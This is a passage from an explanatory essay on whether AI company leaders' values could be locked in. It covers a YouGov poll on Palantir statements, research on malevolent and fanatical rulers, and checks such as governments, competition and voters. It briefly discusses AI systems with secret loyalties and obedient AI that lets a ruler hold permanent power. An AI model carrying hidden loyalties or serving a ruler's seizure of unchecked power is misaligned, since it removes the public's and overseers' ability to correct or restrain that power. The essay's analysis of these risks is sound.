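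Davidson and colleagues propose remedies aimed at coups. They want AI companies to check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

### Do technology leaders and the public want different things?

No published survey appears to compare the heads of frontier AI companies with the public. The closest substitute is an April 2026 YouGov poll on statements from Palantir, which is not one of those companies. Palantir had posted on X 22 statements from *The Technological Republic*, a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. *We asked Americans what they think about 22 Palantir statements on tech* reports that YouGov showed these statements to Americans without naming the source.

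Palantir doesn't train frontier models, and Sam Altman or Dario Amodei might reject much of what Karp and Zamiska wrote. So the poll can only show whether one prominent company's published beliefs are unusual.

YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) gives the full results for 1,120 adult citizens, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This table shows six of the statements, shortened.

| Statement | Everyone: agree / disagree / not sure | Harris voters: agree / disagree | Trump voters: agree / disagree |
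|---|---|---|---|
| AI weapons will be built; what matters is who builds them and why | 60% / 12% / 29% | 60% / 19% | 76% / 7% |
| Silicon Valley's engineers must help defend the country | 52% / 20% / 29% | 52% / 26% | 63% / 17% |
| People should applaud builders such as Musk | 44% / 25% / 31% | 35% / 44% | 66% / 13% |
| Some cultures are regressive and harmful | 43% / 25% / 32% | 38% / 35% | 63% / 16% |
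| America must resist a "hollow pluralism" | 38% / 20% / 41% | 29% / 36% | 59% / 11% |
| Germany and Japan should no longer be militarily weak | 28% / 31% / 41% | 26% / 42% | 40% / 31% |

More people agreed than disagreed with 20 of the 22 statements, and at least half agreed with 11 of them. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the second step, at least for Palantir.

But the question format probably inflated agreement, because YouGov warns that people tend to agree with statements presented this way. Many of Palantir's statements also combine several claims. One links better weapons for Marines to continued debate about military action abroad, so people could agree with it for different reasons.

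The differences between Trump and Harris voters are more useful, since both groups saw the same wording. A leader who rejected "hollow pluralism" would agree with most Trump voters but fewer than a third of Harris voters, so the public doesn't have a single set of values that leaders could share or depart from.

The clearest gap may be over AI itself. In the same poll, 45% expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 32% expected positive ones. People who chose to build AI are presumably more hopeful, though some also warn of disaster.

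Comparing leaders with other elites matters at least as much as comparing them with the public, because generals, government officials or career executives would probably control decisive AI if founders didn't. The poll doesn't cover any of these groups.

### Which values would matter most

Over centuries, a leader's party would probably matter less than how that leader treats people who disagree. MacAskill, quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), contrasts "narrow-minded, parochial, and unreflective" values with open-minded ones. He would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in, but if it is unavoidable, he would like open-minded values to win. A Prospect review of his book agrees that broad dispositions matter more than any particular political or religious morality, because people who were sure of their morals have often been wrong, most obviously about slavery.

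Three qualities seem especially important in a leader. Tolerance leaves critics free to point out mistakes. Concern for outsiders protects people who have no vote in the leader's country or company. Acceptance of outside checks lets others correct a leader who lacks the first two. Leaders of different parties can have or lack these qualities. For example, socialists and libertarians can each accept or refuse to accept losing an election.

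The Palantir poll measures these qualities poorly. Someone who agrees that certain cultures are harmful might be thinking of cultures that practised slavery, and could still be very tolerant.

Donations and endorsements are also weak evidence of these qualities. How leaders arrange their own power is better evidence of whether they accept checks. Musk and Anthropic's founders have very different politics, yet both chose share structures that limit other shareholders' power to overrule them, although Anthropic also has its independent trust.

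### Fanatical and malevolent rulers

Writers on extreme suffering are less worried about a ruler with the wrong tax policy than about one who wants certain people to suffer. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on personality. They call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of four traits:

- **Machiavellianism:** manipulating others for one's own gain, with little regard for morality.
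- **Narcissism:** an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration.
- **Psychopathy:** callousness and a lack of guilt.
- **Sadism:** pleasure in other people's pain.

Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared such traits. They relied on other people to carry out their orders, and they eventually died. A similar ruler with obedient AI and a greatly extended life might face neither limit, and could cause suffering on a far larger scale with nobody able to intervene.

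Fanatics can do as much harm as people who enjoy causing it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus co-wrote, defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into good and evil camps, and are willing to use any means. This definition applies across the political spectrum and covers Nazis, Stalinists and violent religious fundamentalists. Because fanatics are sure they are right, they have a strong reason to lock in their values. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants offers no protection against a fanatical owner.

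Althaus and his co-authors asked 1,084 people in several countries about punishing evil people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to make evil people suffer forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the suffering should last, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers. The results suggest that the wish for extreme punishment isn't limited to a few dictators, though people may say such things in a survey without being willing to act on them.

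The historical evidence is suggestive but imprecise. Althaus and his co-authors found that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, but they judged motives themselves and counted the Second World War as three events. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war "fairly weak". They also acknowledge that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm.

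In the online discussion of the fanaticism essay, one critic objected that respectable governments with confident, mainstream ideas can be dangerous too, citing the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged. Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism was to blame and that the separation of powers, the rule of law and universal rights are the best protection. Althaus also worried that extreme wealth inequality could help oligarchs undermine these safeguards, a concern that applies to very rich technology leaders even if none of them is a fanatic.

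Althaus and Baumann include the heads of major companies among the people whose traits could affect the long-term future. They cite research suggesting that dark traits may be unusually common among business leaders. This research isn't evidence about any particular technology leader. Interviews and social media posts are a poor basis for a diagnosis, and a clever malevolent person would try to appear kind.

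### What could stop lasting influence

Leaders' politics can change too quickly to have a consistent effect on AI. Several prominent supporters of Trump moved away from him within two weeks of the 2026 midterms, so a system trained on their party politics in October might no longer have matched their views by December. This makes a party programme less likely to last. It is much less reassuring about leaders' personalities, because malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a person's life, and a leader can change parties repeatedly while always wanting to stay in charge.

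Governments are another obstacle to tech leaders' values having a lasting effect. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials will try hard to override a company's limits on its AI. But government control could give the power to another small group, and in that dispute the officials wanted fewer restrictions. MacAskill wrote in his 2025 essay that the dominant power after a rapid advance in AI would most likely be a country or an alliance of countries. If that's right, a president's values could matter more than any founder's.

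Competition prevents one company's values from dominating as long as rivals stay close. MacAskill thinks AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Hanson considers such a sudden takeover unlikely, and warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition might itself cause lock-in. Both concerns could be valid. If so, strengthening one government to restrain companies would reduce the risk that a company dominates but increase the risk of lock-in by that government.

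Voters can also overrule very rich people. Musk's record spending didn't save the Republicans in the 2026 midterms, although money sometimes succeeds, as the defeat of California's billionaire tax showed. But elites have to listen to the public partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of those roles, elections might continue but would be easier to ignore. Mass politics is therefore a better protection before anyone gains a decisive advantage through AI than afterwards.

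### Does opportunism make lasting harm less likely?

A leader who changes sides to suit whoever is in power has no firm ideology to impose on the future. Such leaders can also bargain, which fanatics often refuse to do. As long as courts, voters and competitors can still punish them, opportunists are probably less dangerous than true believers, and their positions are fairly easy to predict when it is clear who is about to win power.

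These advantages shrink once a leader no longer needs to please anyone. MacAskill points out that for people who expected to live indefinitely, "mere self-interest would do" as a motive to hold on to power. It would then be hard to predict what an opportunist would do with that power, because their past statements would mostly reflect what earlier audiences wanted to hear.

Opportunism therefore makes ideological lock-in less likely, but it protects much less against permanent personal rule. An opportunist could also help a fanatic without sharing the fanatic's beliefs, as cynical followers of fanatical movements have often done. A company head who supplied a ruler with AI that obeyed every order might help the ruler more than thousands of sincere supporters could.
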